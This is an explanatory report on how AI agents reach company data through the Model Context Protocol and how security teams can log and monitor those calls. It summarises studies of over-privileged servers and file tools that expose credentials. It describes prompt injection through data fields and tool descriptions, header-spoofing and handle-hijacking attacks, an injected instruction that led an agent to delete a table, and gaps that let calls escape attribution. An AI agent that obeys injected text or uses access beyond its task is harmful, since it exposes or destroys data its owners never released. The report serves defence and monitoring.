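# Monitoring the tool interfaces that connect AI agents to enterprise data

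## How AI agents reach company data through the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard that lets AI applications find and use outside tools and data. Anthropic released it in November 2024. Companies use it to connect AI agents, which are language models that take actions as well as write text, to systems such as customer databases, document stores, ticket trackers and data warehouses. A connected agent can look up a contract or correct a customer's address by itself. It can also read records that nobody meant it to read, or use them in ways their owner would forbid, using the same kinds of requests it sends for legitimate work.

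Security teams therefore monitor the connection. They can log when an agent discovers a data source, requests a list of the operations available there, and fetches data. How much they can conclude from those logs depends on what the agent sends and whose identity is attached to it at each step.

### Why companies settled on one protocol

A language model without tools can only produce instructions for a person to carry out. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes a person opening the calendar, finding the document and updating the customer record one instruction at a time, while the model works without access to the current state of those systems. Connecting the model to the systems removes the need for a person to carry out each step. But if every connection needs its own code, ten AI applications and fifty business systems could require up to 500 separate integrations. With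 a common protocol, each application and each system implements the protocol once, for a total of 60 implementations.

Anthropic's competitors quickly recognized the protocol's value. *MCP vs A2A in 2026* highlights 26 March 2025, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced support for the protocol across OpenAI's products. Anthropic later gave the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a body under the Linux Foundation. In *Two Years of MCP Builders*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) count more than 2,500 contributors.

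The usual measure of adoption is downloads of the software development kits (SDKs) that programmers use to build MCP software. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation* put these at more than 97 million a month around the time of the handover. By July 2026 the figure had passed 400 million, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). In late November, Faisal (2026) reported the company's newest figure, more than 700 million, in *Anthropic's MCP Passes 700 Million Monthly Downloads*. The November 2026 update of *The Complete Guide to Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) used public package registries to arrive at about 656 million for the thirty days to mid-November, so the company's figure is at least roughly right.

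Downloads are a poor measure of use because an automated build that reinstalls a package every night can add thirty downloads a month without a single new user. AgentMarketIndex's *MCP servers ranked by measured installs* (2026) counted 78,140 publicly listed servers on 5 December 2026 but found install counts for only 24,806 of them, and ten listings accounted for about 65% of all the installs it measured. Counts of actual calls measure use more directly. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' MCP tool calls in August 2026 were 98 times their January level, a striking rise, though it doesn't give the January level. When the Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced its July release, Honeycomb, whose product lets engineers query data about running software, said that agents now make nearly 20% of its monthly interactive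 queries.

The public server counts also leave out the servers that matter most for company data, because the official registry does not accept private servers. The Agentic AI Foundation describes teams behind corporate firewalls connecting MCP every day to Salesforce (customer records), Jira (work tickets), internal wikis and Snowflake (a data warehouse). The number of such servers is unknown.

### Host, client, server, tool and resource

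Marta is an account manager at a fictional company that rents out office equipment on yearly contracts. She asks the company's AI assistant which customer contracts come up for renewal before April.

The assistant is the *host*, the AI application that the user works with. It runs the model and connects to servers. A *server* is a program that offers tools or data to agents, and it usually holds the credential for the system behind it. The host connects to each server through a separate component called a *client*. Marta's assistant has two clients, one for a contracts server that provides access to the customer database and one for an email server.

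The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) states as a design principle that a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers. The full conversation stays with the host. This protects the servers from one another, but the model works with whatever they all return, so it can put a customer's name from the contracts server into its next call to the email server. Marta wants this when she asks the model to write to the customer, but a record can also leave the company this way.

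A server can run on the user's machine or elsewhere on a network. *MCP 2026-07-28* (Jaiswal, 2026) reports that the protocol's designers had local servers in mind, with one desktop application connecting to one process on the same machine, and that many early servers had no authentication. The contracts server in the example is remote and uses HTTP because the whole sales department shares it.

A server mainly offers tools and resources. A *tool* is a function that the model can call, such as a database search. A *resource* is a piece of data with its own address, such as a file or a description of a database's tables. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them based on the user's request. Under the protocol's *Resources* (2026), the host application decides how resources enter the model's context. The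 contracts server offers one tool, `list_contracts`, and one resource, a description of the contracts table. The protocol's *Architecture overview* gives a database example with a similar layout, but it also lists database records among the things a resource can contain, so both tools and resources can carry sensitive data.

### From Marta's question to the database

The assistant first has to know that the contracts server exists. Learning this, and learning what the server supports, is *server discovery*.

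The official catalogue of public servers, the Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry*, holds metadata: a server's name, where to find it and how to start it. Its operators tie each name to a verified GitHub account or internet domain but leave the scanning of server code to others. A company with internal servers needs its own registry. Anthropic's *MCP Subregistry Server* also recommends such a registry to control which servers are available to a company's AI tools. A programmer can skip registries and write a server's address into a configuration file. In Marta's company, an administrator set up the connection. Anthropic offers a feature that lets an administrator authorize a server once, after which employees get access through their existing groups when they first log in.

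The assistant's client can now send the server a `server/discover` request. The reply lists the protocol versions and features that the server supports. It usually also gives the server's name and software version, and sometimes includes a plain-language note on how a model should use the server. The Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) requires every server to implement this request, but clients don't have to send it. A client may instead call a tool directly and handle any version error that comes back. The server's operator supplies the name in the reply, and the protocol does not verify it. The specification warns clients against relying on it for security decisions.

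The next step is *tool listing*, also called tool enumeration. The client sends `tools/list`, and the server returns each tool's name, description and argument schema. For `list_contracts`, the description might read "Returns customer contracts with a renewal date before the given day", and the schema would name one argument, a date. The list can depend on the caller's authorization, so Marta may get fewer tools than the finance director. The host merges the lists from all its servers into one catalogue and gives it to the model. Each list also has a lifetime during which the client may reuse it (five minutes in the documentation's example), so a tool call without a listing request just before it is normal.

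With the catalogue in its context, the model matches Marta's question to `list_contracts` and fills in the date. The specification recommends, without requiring it, that a person should always be able to refuse a tool call, and that the client should show the arguments first. Marta clicks "allow", and the client sends a *tool call*:

```
POST /mcp HTTP/1.1
Mcp-Name: list_contracts
Mcp-Method: tools/call
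MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 3,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "list_contracts",
    "arguments": { "renewal_before": "2027-04-01" },
    "_meta": {
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/protocolVersion": "2026-07-28",
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientInfo": {
        "name": "office-assistant",
        "version": "1.0.0"
      },
      "io.modelcontextprotocol/clientCapabilities": {}
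    }
  }
}
```

The block above the JSON contains the HTTP headers, except for a few routine ones and the one that carries the access token. Two of them repeat the method and the tool's name so that a *gateway* can act on them without reading the body. A gateway is an intermediary through which a company routes agents' traffic and where it can log or block that traffic. Faking the headers should not work, because servers reject a request whose headers and body don't match, as the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained when it published the release candidate.

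The Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) requires every request to include the protocol version and the client's capabilities in its `_meta` field. A server must reject a request that lacks either. The client's name and version are optional. The July 2026 version dropped sessions, so the server can't get this information from an earlier handshake.

The contracts server checks the argument and uses it to write its own query, such as `SELECT customer, renewal_date, annual_value FROM contracts WHERE renewal_date < '2027-04-01'`. It logs in to the database as `svc_contracts`, an account that the IT department created for this server, with a password that the server holds and the assistant never receives. The database returns fourteen rows, the server includes them in its reply, and the model writes Marta a list. If the server had needed more information, such as a sales region, it could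 have replied with a request for input, and the client would have repeated the call with the answer attached.

### Who made the request?

Marta, the assistant and `svc_contracts` each have a fair claim to be the answer.

Marta, the employee, logged in to the assistant, so the host can identify her. The contracts server can identify her only through the access token in the request, since under the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* a client makes requests "on behalf of a resource owner". If a server runs without authorization, which the protocol permits, or if the whole department shares one token, the server cannot distinguish Marta from a colleague. *Why MCP security is different* goes further, stating that the protocol does not inherently carry the user's identity, so a server cannot determine who began a request. That is right for servers that run without authorization or accept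 shared tokens, but it seems too strong for a server that accepts only personal tokens.

The agent appears in the request as `office-assistant`. Like the server's name, this is self-reported, so any program can send the same string, or none at all if configured that way. Even an accurate name identifies only the application, not the conversation or the task the model was working on.

`svc_contracts` is the only one of the three that reaches the database. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that a server must not pass the client's token on to a system behind it. Any token the server uses there must be a separate one, because a token for one service should not open another. The example assumes the simpler arrangement, in which everyone at Marta's company shares one account, so the database log shows that `svc_contracts` read fourteen rows at 10:42.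 The entry would look the same if a trainee or a script had asked the question. If the server instead obtained a separate token for each employee at the system behind it, the database could log Marta's name.

Permissions also depend on the server's account. Suppose Marta may see only her own region's contracts, but `svc_contracts` can read all of them. Then only the server's own code prevents her from seeing the other regions' contracts. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, in which a program with wide authority acts for someone with less and can end up giving that person access they shouldn't have.

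When one agent hands work to another, it adds a step to the chain. Marta's assistant might send the fourteen contracts to an agent that the legal department runs for reviewing renewal terms. The Agent2Agent protocol, which Google introduced in April 2025, supports such handoffs. Each agent publishes an "agent card", a short machine-readable document with its name, web address, skills and the kind of login it expects. Other agents read the card and send the agent tasks. The card need not list the tools and databases behind those skills, and the agent that receives a task still has to read the records, quite possibly through an MCP server. That is probably one reason why most of the public evidence on agents' data access concerns MCP. Another is that many MCP servers have public source code and a public registry lists them, so researchers can collect and test them.

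### What can go wrong

*Misuse* is the use of an agent's access for a purpose that its owner would forbid, whether by an outsider, an employee or the agent itself. Suppose a colleague of Marta's has accepted a job with a competitor. In his last week, he asks the assistant for every contract in the country, with prices and contacts. The tool accepts the call, and the account has permission to read the rows. Only his purpose is wrong, and the request doesn't include it.

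*Unintended access* is a read or write that the permissions allowed but nobody meant to allow. Suppose the IT department gave `svc_contracts` read access to the whole customer database, because that was quicker than choosing tables, and later added a general search tool to the server. Before calling a customer, Marta asks the agent what the company knows about them, and the answer includes their bank details. Her question was reasonable, and no permission check failed. Engineers call permissions beyond what an account needs *excess privilege*.

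The departing colleague could also have fetched the bank details, so the cases overlap, but they pose different problems for a monitor. His requests may stand out by their number or timing, while hers look like ordinary work until someone compares what the agent read with what it needed to answer the question.

An outsider with no login at the company can also steer an agent through *prompt injection*, which means placing text in data the agent reads so that the agent follows it as if it were an instruction. For example, a customer who can write in a contract's notes field can put such text there, and the agent reads it when Marta asks for a summary. The resulting requests come from the real assistant and carry Marta's real token.

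*Tool poisoning* is prompt injection in a tool's own description. The model reads descriptions when it receives the catalogue, so the injected text can take effect even if the tool is never called. Reviewing a tool at installation gives limited protection. *Why MCP security is different* points out that the operator of a remote server can change its descriptions at any time without any action by the victim, whereas a change to a local server arrives as a package update that the user must install and could in principle inspect.

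### How to score a detector

*Behavioural monitoring* means comparing activity with rules or with a *baseline*, which is a record of normal activity. If the sales department's assistants normally fetch a few dozen contracts at a time during office hours, a call that returns nine thousand at midnight departs from the baseline. It may still be harmless if the finance department is closing its books for the year.

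Detectors miss some attacks and flag some harmless calls, and three figures describe how often. Suppose that in one month the contracts server receives 10,020 calls, of which 20 belong to attacks, and that a detector flags 18 of those 20 along with 100 of the 10,000 harmless calls. *Recall* is the share of attack calls that the detector flags, here 90%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of harmless calls that it flags, here 1%. *Precision* is the share of flagged calls that belong to attacks, here 18 out of 118, or about 15%, so a brochure could give the same detector a score of 90% or 15% depending on whether it reports recall or precision.

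## What the protocol's text leaves open and what a monitor can see

A detector can only evaluate recorded calls, and MCP leaves most of the recording to the people who build and run the software. The specification and its official guidance show which events must occur, which fields a request must carry and which checks a developer may skip, but not how often a skipped check leads to harm.

### What the NSA objected to

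The US National Security Agency (NSA) published its guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, in May 2026, two months before the protocol's latest revision. The agency worked from the November 2025 revision, in which a client opened its connection with a handshake and the server could assign a session ID for the client to include in later requests. The NSA objects that the protocol does not define how to tie a session to an identity, so developers may add that link or leave it out. A contracts server could therefore record forty requests in one session with nothing to show that Marta sent them. The agency also says that many implementations have no authentication, but it gives no count.

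Servers that do check who is calling often don't distinguish between permission to read a record and permission to delete one, a distinction databases have long made. Client and server also have no standard way to exchange role permissions when they connect, so a monitor could not detect from the traffic alone that a sales employee had used a tool meant for the finance department. The company would have to supply its own list of who may do what.

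The third complaint is that a server can change after a user approves it. Its operator can alter what it does or which data it reaches, often without a new approval prompt. The NSA warns that a harmless, approved service could later start reading sensitive resources without triggering any review. A monitor that ignores approved servers would miss such changes.

MCP servers rely on bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. The agency found no requirement in the core specification for token expiry, rotation or revocation. Anyone who obtains a valid token can impersonate the legitimate client, and the log will then show the legitimate client's name.

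Finally, the NSA complains that the specification gives basic guidance on logging but leaves the audit requirements to implementers. The agency found that many implementers record nothing or only minimal operational metadata. It supports its concerns with examples of real flaws but gives no figures on how common they are.

### What the NSA would have companies log

The NSA recommends logging every tool call with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, a cryptographic hash of the result. It also recommends that companies send these records to the systems where they already collect security events, so that analysts can look for unexpected tool calls.

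A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data. For Marta's question, the log entry would contain the date she asked about, her name, the account `svc_contracts` and a hash of the fourteen contracts, but not the contracts. If the same text later turns up at a competitor, an investigator can compute its hash and find the call that produced it. This only works on an exact copy, because changing one character changes the hash. A monitor that receives only hashes also can't tell whether the server returned fourteen contracts or nine thousand. Recording the number of rows as well seems sensible, although the guidance does not mention it.

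Logging exact parameters can also capture sensitive data. A search for a named customer's unpaid invoices puts that customer's name in the log, which then needs its own protection.

Security proxies that understand MCP are an obvious place to collect all this. The agency describes them as limited and still maturing. They may offer partial protection, but it advises care in using them, especially with sensitive data. That caution is reasonable because a proxy that inspects results receives every record the agents fetch.

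### Four places to put a monitor

A company can record a tool call at the host, a gateway, the server or the data store behind it. The comparison below is an inference from the protocol's design, applied to Marta's company, not a published result.

| Place | What its log can contain | Identity available | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | The question, the conversation, the tool catalogue, every call and its result | Marta, from her login | The database query; calls made from other applications |
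| Gateway | Method and tool name; arguments and results if it reads message bodies | The person the token belongs to; the client's self-reported name | The question; local servers; traffic that bypasses the gateway |
| Server | Arguments, the query it wrote, the result | The person the token belongs to, if the server requires a token | The conversation; calls to other servers |
| Data store | The query and, depending on its settings, the rows read, including by programs that don't use MCP | `svc_contracts` | The question, the agent and the tool |

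The host has the most complete record of any one task. It is the only place where an analyst could recognize unintended access by comparing Marta's question about a customer with the bank details that came back. But the departing colleague could connect to the contracts server with his own script, and the assistant's log would not record it.

A gateway would show calls from a user's script alongside the assistant's, but only if the company's network forces all traffic through it. An access token is only a string of characters, so the gateway must validate it with the company's login system before it can attach a user's name to a call. A server running on an employee's laptop usually exchanges messages with the host application inside the machine, where a network gateway can't record them.

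Monitoring is hardest to bypass at the data store, because every read of the contracts table goes through the database, whether it began with an agent, a script or an administrator. But all the agents' reads arrive under `svc_contracts`, so a read of nine thousand rows at midnight would stand out, though nobody could tell from the database which employee was responsible.

Even working out which server an entry refers to can be difficult. *Governance as Infrastructure* (Nwodo and Garg, 2026) describes a composite company, assembled from common patterns, with around 50 server endpoints. Roughly seven of them serve the same product, in testing, staging and production variants. The list of connections does not show who owns each endpoint or which ones handle regulated data. A monitor would need a separate inventory with that information to treat a read from a test database differently from a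 read of customer records.

To see Marta's name, her question and the rows in one record, a company must therefore combine logs from several places. The July 2026 revision changed what those logs have in common.

### Linking calls without a session

The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of sessions first. Under earlier revisions, a server could assign a session ID, which each later request carried. If the departing colleague had made sixty calls in an evening through a server that assigned sessions, all sixty would have carried the same ID. An analyst who found one suspicious call could have used that ID to retrieve the other fifty-nine. Servers never had to assign sessions, so this worked only in some deployments.

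Under the new revision, the sixty calls are independent requests, and different copies of the server may handle them, each with its own log. The connection can't replace the session, because the Model Context Protocol now allows a client to mix unrelated requests on one connection and forbids servers to treat that connection as a conversation. The number in each request's `id` field doesn't help much either, because it only has to differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests and can be reused once a request is answered.

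Analysts are left with the access token for grouping calls. If every employee has a personal token, an analyst can group calls by person and time, but can't separate one task from another if an employee's assistant was working on several. If a department shares a token, each employee's calls are mixed with everybody else's. These consequences are inferences, but Nwodo and Garg reach much the same conclusion, that the session used to group an interaction's calls automatically and companies now have to build that link themselves.

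Some tools offer a partial replacement. A server that needs to remember something between calls can return a *handle*, an identifier that the model passes back as an ordinary argument. For example, a tool that prepares a large export might return an export number, which the model would include in the later call to download the file. Anyone who logs arguments can match the two calls. But `list_contracts` needs no memory between calls, so it would have no handle.

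*The New MCP Specification*, written by Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri at the security company Akamai before the final text appeared, warns that an attacker could guess or alter handles and take over another user's work. Under the Model Context Protocol's design guidance, servers should check the caller's authorization against the handle on every call, but a server can ignore this guidance and still conform. A log with both the handle and the token would at least show that one person created an export and another downloaded it, which might be an attack or a colleague taking over the job.

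Counting calls has become a little less reliable. A client must use a new `id` when it repeats a call to supply missing information, and it must send a new request if the connection breaks before the reply is complete. A monitor that counts requests could therefore record two calls for one action by Marta, and a baseline built from last spring's traffic may need recalculating.

### Discovery and tool listing become weaker signals

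Before July, each connection began with a handshake that a log could record as its first entry. The handshake included the client's name, version and capabilities. Every request now carries these details, although the client's name and version have become optional. A client can skip the `server/discover` request and begin with a tool call.

The absence of a discovery call therefore means very little. A call that does appear is also ambiguous, because the Model Context Protocol recommends that clients compatible with both old and new local servers send one first to find out which kind they have reached. The client may then keep the reply, for an hour in the specification's example. An alert on discovery calls would catch an intruder who happened to send one, but it would also fire on a great deal of ordinary software checking versions.

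The reply to `tools/list` must now specify how long it stays valid and whether different users may share it. If sharing is allowed, a gateway can store a copy and answer the next request itself. The server's log would then have no record of that request, even though an agent had received the full list. A company that wants to count listings has to count them at the gateway or the host.

How much of this traffic disappears depends on cache settings. By default, the official Python kit for building servers marks every list as immediately out of date and private to one user, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, so a client that follows those hints will keep requesting lists from the server. Two companies with identical staff could therefore list tools at very different rates because their programmers chose different cache times, and a threshold taken from one would not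 suit the other.

Caching also complicates the NSA's concern about changes after approval. The Model Context Protocol proposal on caching states that a server may change its tools before the stated caching period ends. The server should then notify clients, but only those that have subscribed to such notices, so the model may work for a while from a description that the server has already replaced. Körbächer (2026) points out the opposite danger in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, which is that a poisoned description in a shared cache reaches every client until the copy expires.

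The change probably helps a monitor in one way, because the new rules no longer allow the tool list to vary from one connection to the next. The list may still depend on the caller's credentials and change over time. A company can therefore save the list that Marta's token returns, compare it with the next day's, and attribute any difference to a change in her permissions or in the server. Under the old rules, the connection alone could have caused the difference.

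### Tool names in headers, and Akamai's objection

Gateways used to have to read the message body to identify which tool an agent was calling. Körbächer gives the example of a security team that wants to limit each customer to ten `execute_sql` calls a minute. Reading every body to enforce this limit took a lot of computation and was fragile, and in his experience most teams never wrote such rules. Now the HTTP headers of every call include the method and the tool's name, so the gateway can count calls without reading the body.

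When an agent reads a resource, the name header contains the resource's address, so a gateway that doesn't inspect content can still log which file the agent opened. Servers can also choose individual arguments, such as a region, for clients to copy into headers. Headers never include results, so Marta's fourteen contracts and her colleague's nine thousand look the same from headers alone if both used `list_contracts`.

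Zavodchik and colleagues object that an attacker could put one value in the header and a different one in the body, so that a gateway would log and permit a harmless tool while the server ran another. They are right that duplicating the value creates this risk. But the Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) requires any server that processes the body to compare the two values and, if they differ, reject the request with status 400 and a `HeaderMismatch` error. The attack therefore fails on a server that follows the specification.

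The same document acknowledges a gap in this reply. Older revisions did not have these headers, so a server running one isn't required to compare anything. The specification therefore advises gateways that enforce rules on headers to check the protocol version first, and to reject requests with an older version or none. Körbächer suggests instead sending older traffic through a gateway that reads bodies. A company will probably need to do one or the other for some time. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*, software built with the official TypeScript kit keeps using the 2025 protocol unless its developer explicitly chooses the new one.

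A rejected mismatch is useful evidence, and Nwodo and Garg recommend treating it as a security event rather than a routine error. To do that, the gateway has to record the server's response along with the request. Otherwise its log will show a call to a harmless tool and no sign that the server refused it.

Zavodchik and colleagues also warn that developers might copy a password or a customer's personal details into a header, where every proxy and logging system on the route could store it. The specification advises developers not to mark sensitive parameters for copying into headers, but does not prohibit it. A company that starts logging MCP headers should check which arguments its servers put in them.

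### Trace identifiers and the end of protocol logging

The best replacement for the session is probably the trace identifier. Before the revision, several kits already attached one to requests, following the conventions of OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does. The Model Context Protocol proposal on tracing made the field names official so that different products would not invent their own. The specification's example looks like this:

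```
"traceparent": "00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01"
```

The first part gives the format's version. The second identifies the whole trace and stays the same at every step. The third identifies the step that made this request, so software can arrange the steps in a tree. The last includes a flag that, when set, means the caller may have recorded the trace.

Suppose an analyst wants to know who prompted the database entry at 10:42. If the server handles three calls a second and the two machines' clocks may differby up to two seconds either way, about twelve calls could have caused that entry. The analyst has to compare the calls' arguments and guess. If the host, the server and the database all log the same trace identifier, the analyst can match the entry to its call immediately. But the contracts server must pass the identifier on with its query and the database must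 store it, and MCP's rules don't cover databases.

Clients also don't have to send a trace identifier. The Model Context Protocol fixes the format, but the sender supplies the value. A departing colleague's script could leave the identifier out or reuse an old one, so it is safer to treat trace identifiers as a way to follow cooperative software than as proof of who did what. The identifier is in the message body, so a gateway that reads only headers will miss it unless the client repeats it in an HTTP header, as much web software does.

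Traces are also unreliable as long-term records because, as Nwodo and Garg note, companies typically keep only a sample of them, and not for long. If a company keeps one trace in ten at random, the trace of a single harmful call has a 90% chance of being discarded. Nwodo and Garg recommend that each service write a permanent record of every request, including the trace identifier. Gateways should do the same for the calls they block, because those calls never reach the server and it would have no record of them. This creates many records, since one task can produce dozens of tool calls.

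The revision also deprecates the protocol's logging feature, which let a server send log messages to the client. This is a limited loss for monitoring because the messages went to the application that made the request, which is a poor place to keep evidence about that application. The feature will keep working for at least twelve months, but a server is now allowed to send log messages only for requests that ask for them. A security team that relied on these messages could see them stop after an upgrade, even if the agents' behavior hasn't changed.

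In its place, the Model Context Protocol project recommends OpenTelemetry for structured records and the standard error output for local servers. Companies that set this up can send server logs straight to a system they control, which is an improvement. But the recommendation doesn't require any server to keep an audit log.

### Authorization is still optional

The final text of the revised Model Context Protocol specification states that "Authorization is **OPTIONAL** for MCP implementations", and the November 2025 revision has the same sentence. This contradicts Zavodchik and colleagues, who write that the revision "forces a move to strict OAuth 2.1 requirements", the common standard for access tokens. They also count weak authentication among the risks that the revision reduces or eliminates.

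The protocol's authorization rules are optional. If a server adopts them, the client must send a token with every HTTP request, and the server must check that the token was meant for it. Servers that use HTTP should follow these rules, while local servers should instead take their credentials from the environment they run in. A company can therefore run a fully conforming server whose log contains no verified user, and a monitor can't take the protocol version in a request as a sign that anyone has logged in.

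### Which of the NSA's complaints the revision answers

The revision fully resolves one complaint in the NSA's executive summary, that MCP reverses the usual pattern by letting servers make requests of clients. A server can now ask for input only while handling a client's request, and it does so in its reply, so there is a record of which request led to an unexpected prompt.

The protocol no longer has sessions, so the complaint about sessions and identities no longer applies as written, but the underlying problem remains wherever a server accepts requests without a personal token. Removing sessions also removes the risk of stolen session IDs, though tokens can still be stolen. The listed changes tie a client's registered credentials to the authorization service that issued them and add a check against confusing one such service with another, but none sets a maximum lifetime for tokens or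 a rule for revoking them. Körbächer explains that a server that caches the result of a token check for sixty seconds may accept a token for up to that long after a company revokes it.

There is less progress on roles. A server may show each caller only the tools their permissions allow, and when it refuses a call for lack of permission, it should identify the missing permission. These refusals are worth logging. The protocol still has no shared set of roles, so a client cannot determine, for example, that a particular user may read contracts but not change them unless the server's developer has expressed this somehow.

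The complaint about changes after approval is still valid. Cache times and change notices help a client keep its catalogue up to date, but the specification does not require the client to ask Marta again when the description of a tool she approved changes.

The complaint about audit logs also still holds, although good logs are now easier to build because tool names are in the headers and trace identifiers have agreed names. Under the Model Context Protocol, clients "should" log tool use for audit purposes, but a server that keeps no record of who read which contract still conforms to the July revision.

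## Studies of how much access server code asks for

When a company records little about its agents' calls, the permissions behind those calls matter more, because they limit the damage a bad call can do. Researchers have examined the public source code of thousands of MCP servers. They can learn which operations a server could perform from its code, and what kind of account it is supposed to use from its setup instructions. But this does not show whether anyone ever performed those operations, or whether a company that installed the server followed the instructions. These studies therefore measure possible access in public software, which may differ a good deal from what companies run internally.

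### Administrator accounts for servers that only read

Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, started from 10,862 server records in two public collections. They identified 272 servers that work with SQL databases and retrieved the code of 254. The other 18 were private or unavailable.

For each server, the researchers compared the authority it requested with the authority it used. They identified the requested authority from setup instructions, permission statements and connection settings, and the used authority from the queries and database calls in the code. They sorted both into the same three classes: reading records, writing them, and administering the database, which includes changing its tables and managing its accounts. A server was over-privileged if it requested a higher class than its code used. Suppose the contracts server's installation guide has Marta's IT department create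 an account that can read and change contracts, but the code contains only a `SELECT` query. The server counts as over-privileged because it requests write access but only reads records.

By this measure, 207 of the 254 servers (81.5%) requested too much. Forty-seven explicitly asked for all privileges or for a root or superuser account, which can do anything. Of those 47, the code in 31 only read or inserted rows. One recommended a superuser account for reading three tables of metadata. Ma and colleagues also found hardcoded credentials, meaning passwords or complete connection details written into the code, in 46 repositories (18.1%). Excluding placeholders, they counted 252 passwords. The code doesn't indicate how many of these still give access to a live database.

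The 81.5% could be wrong in either direction. It could be too high because the comparison left out queries that arrive only at run time, so a server with a general "run this SQL" tool may use more of its authority than its code suggests. It could be too low because the three classes are very coarse. For example, `svc_contracts` can read the whole customer database, including bank details, when its original task needs one table. It would still pass because it requests "read" and uses "read".

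*MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, includes this finer kind of excess. Its example is a Salesforce tool that can retrieve any record but needs only sales opportunities. It also describes permissions that accumulate as new features request more access and nobody withdraws the old access when a feature is removed. For sensitive records, the undercount probably matters more than the overcount, since an agent can leak them with read access alone.

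Excess privilege is common outside MCP too. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) examined 789 serverless applications, which are programs that a cloud provider runs only when something calls them. It found that 47.7% held more permissions than they needed. The median application had nine permissions and needed one. Ma and colleagues' figure for MCP servers is nearly twice as high, but the two aren't directly comparable. The serverless study counted individual permissions that developers had granted, while Ma and colleagues looked at what servers' documentation requests. An IT department can set up an account with fewer permissions than the installation guide requests.

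### A ceiling for each server

The obvious remedy is to give each server its own database account with only the permissions it needs. Ma and colleagues accept this as a strong baseline, but many servers share an account. If a reporting server and a maintenance server both log in as `svc_contracts`, they get the same permissions, and the database log doesn't show which of them ran a query.

Ma and colleagues demonstrated the danger of excess access with a server that was meant only for reports but whose account had administrator rights. Misleading text in the agent's context led the server to delete a table of users' names and email addresses. The database accepted the command and logged it as an administrative operation by an authenticated account. An analyst reading the log would see the deletion but not that the command came from a reporting server.

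MAP is also the name of the system built to supply this missing information. An administrator sets each server process's maximum access level to read, write or administer. When the process sends a query, MAP intercepts it inside the operating system, before it reaches the database, and classifies it by its first keyword.

| Class of operation | First keyword | Ceilings that allow it |
|---|---|---|
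| Read | `SELECT` | Read, write, administer |
| Write | `INSERT`, `UPDATE`, `DELETE` | Write, administer |
| Administer | `CREATE`, `DROP`, `ALTER`, `TRUNCATE`, or any unrecognized keyword | Administer |

With the classes in the order read < write < administer, the rule is:

```
allow the operation if class(operation) ≤ ceiling(process)
```

If the operation exceeds the ceiling, the server gets an error and the database never receives the query. If it passes, the database still applies its own permissions. MAP records the process, class and decision each time, and an administrator can run it in an audit mode that records violations without blocking them. This record may be as useful for monitoring as the blocking, because it distinguishes two servers that look identical in the database's log.

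Treating unrecognized keywords as administration is safe, but it restricts some harmless queries. Under the published rule, a report query that begins with `WITH`, as many complicated ones do, would need an administrator's ceiling. The controlled tests used only the eight keywords in the table. MAP classified all 2,000 test queries correctly, and none of the queries it refused appeared in the database logs.

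The researchers then tried MAP on real servers. They got 123 of the 254 running; the others had incomplete code, missing dependencies or requirements the laboratory couldn't meet. The legitimate operations they tried on the running servers continued to work. This was a favorable test, because they had set each ceiling by reading the server's code and choosing the lowest class that covered everything in it. An administrator who guesses a ceiling from a product description would probably block something useful at first.

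The operations that MAP blocked are better evidence. Of the 47 servers that explicitly requested unlimited accounts, 33 could run. MAP blocked every test operation above their ceilings, even though the database accounts would have allowed it. However, 11 of the 33 contained real administrative functions, so they received the highest ceiling, under which MAP blocks nothing.

The check added an average of 28 microseconds (4.4%) to a query. The increase was larger for the slowest queries, reaching 725 microseconds (39.6%) at the 99th percentile. Median throughput fell by 13.6%, from 1,418 to 1,225 queries a second. Marta would not notice the delay in an assistant that takes seconds to answer, but a company with a heavily loaded database might notice the lost throughput.

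A read ceiling would have prevented the table's deletion. It would not stop Marta's departing colleague from fetching every contract in the country, or her assistant from retrieving a customer's bank details, because both requests are `SELECT` queries. MAP does not restrict which tables a query may read or how many rows it may return, and everyone who uses the same server process has the same ceiling. The design also assumes that the server and the database run on the same machine, so the results may not apply to a company that runs them on separate machines.

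### Tools that can open the wrong files

A server on an employee's laptop often runs with the employee's own permissions, not under a separate account that could be restricted, so it can open any file the employee can. *My Credentials, Please* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies the consequences. When a user approves a tool call, the approval covers the tool and its arguments, but it doesn't confine the server process to particular folders. If the tool's code doesn't check the file path either, a tool for managing a software project can return a password file from elsewhere on the laptop.

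Huang and colleagues catalogued 21,097 servers from nine registries and classified 4,806 that they could install and start. Of these, 787 (16.4%) could handle files in some way although their main function was something else. That count would include legitimate uses, such as a note-taking server that saves its notes to disk. The researchers call the figure a coarse screen, and they did not measure the accuracy of the language model that assigned the labels.

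They got firmer evidence by running selected tools. For each one, they inferred which folders it needed for its job and planted a fake credential outside them. They then made three tests:

1. Without restrictions, an out-of-bounds request had to expose the fake credential.
2. Inside a sandbox limited to the inferred folders, a normal request had to succeed.
3. Inside the same sandbox, the out-of-bounds request had to fail.

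The researchers confirmed 150 cases this way. In 136, the reply to the first test contained the exact fake credential. The evidence for the other 14 was different, such as a file the tool had written. Each case is a combination of a tool and a policy, so dividing 150 by the number of servers would not give the share of servers that are vulnerable. The count also depends on the accuracy of the inferred folders, which the researchers did not measure.

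The 150 cases show that a sandbox can contain these flaws in a wide range of tools. Huang and colleagues conclude that it does so reliably and without disrupting normal work, but the cases can't establish that by themselves, because the study counted only cases that passed the sandbox tests.

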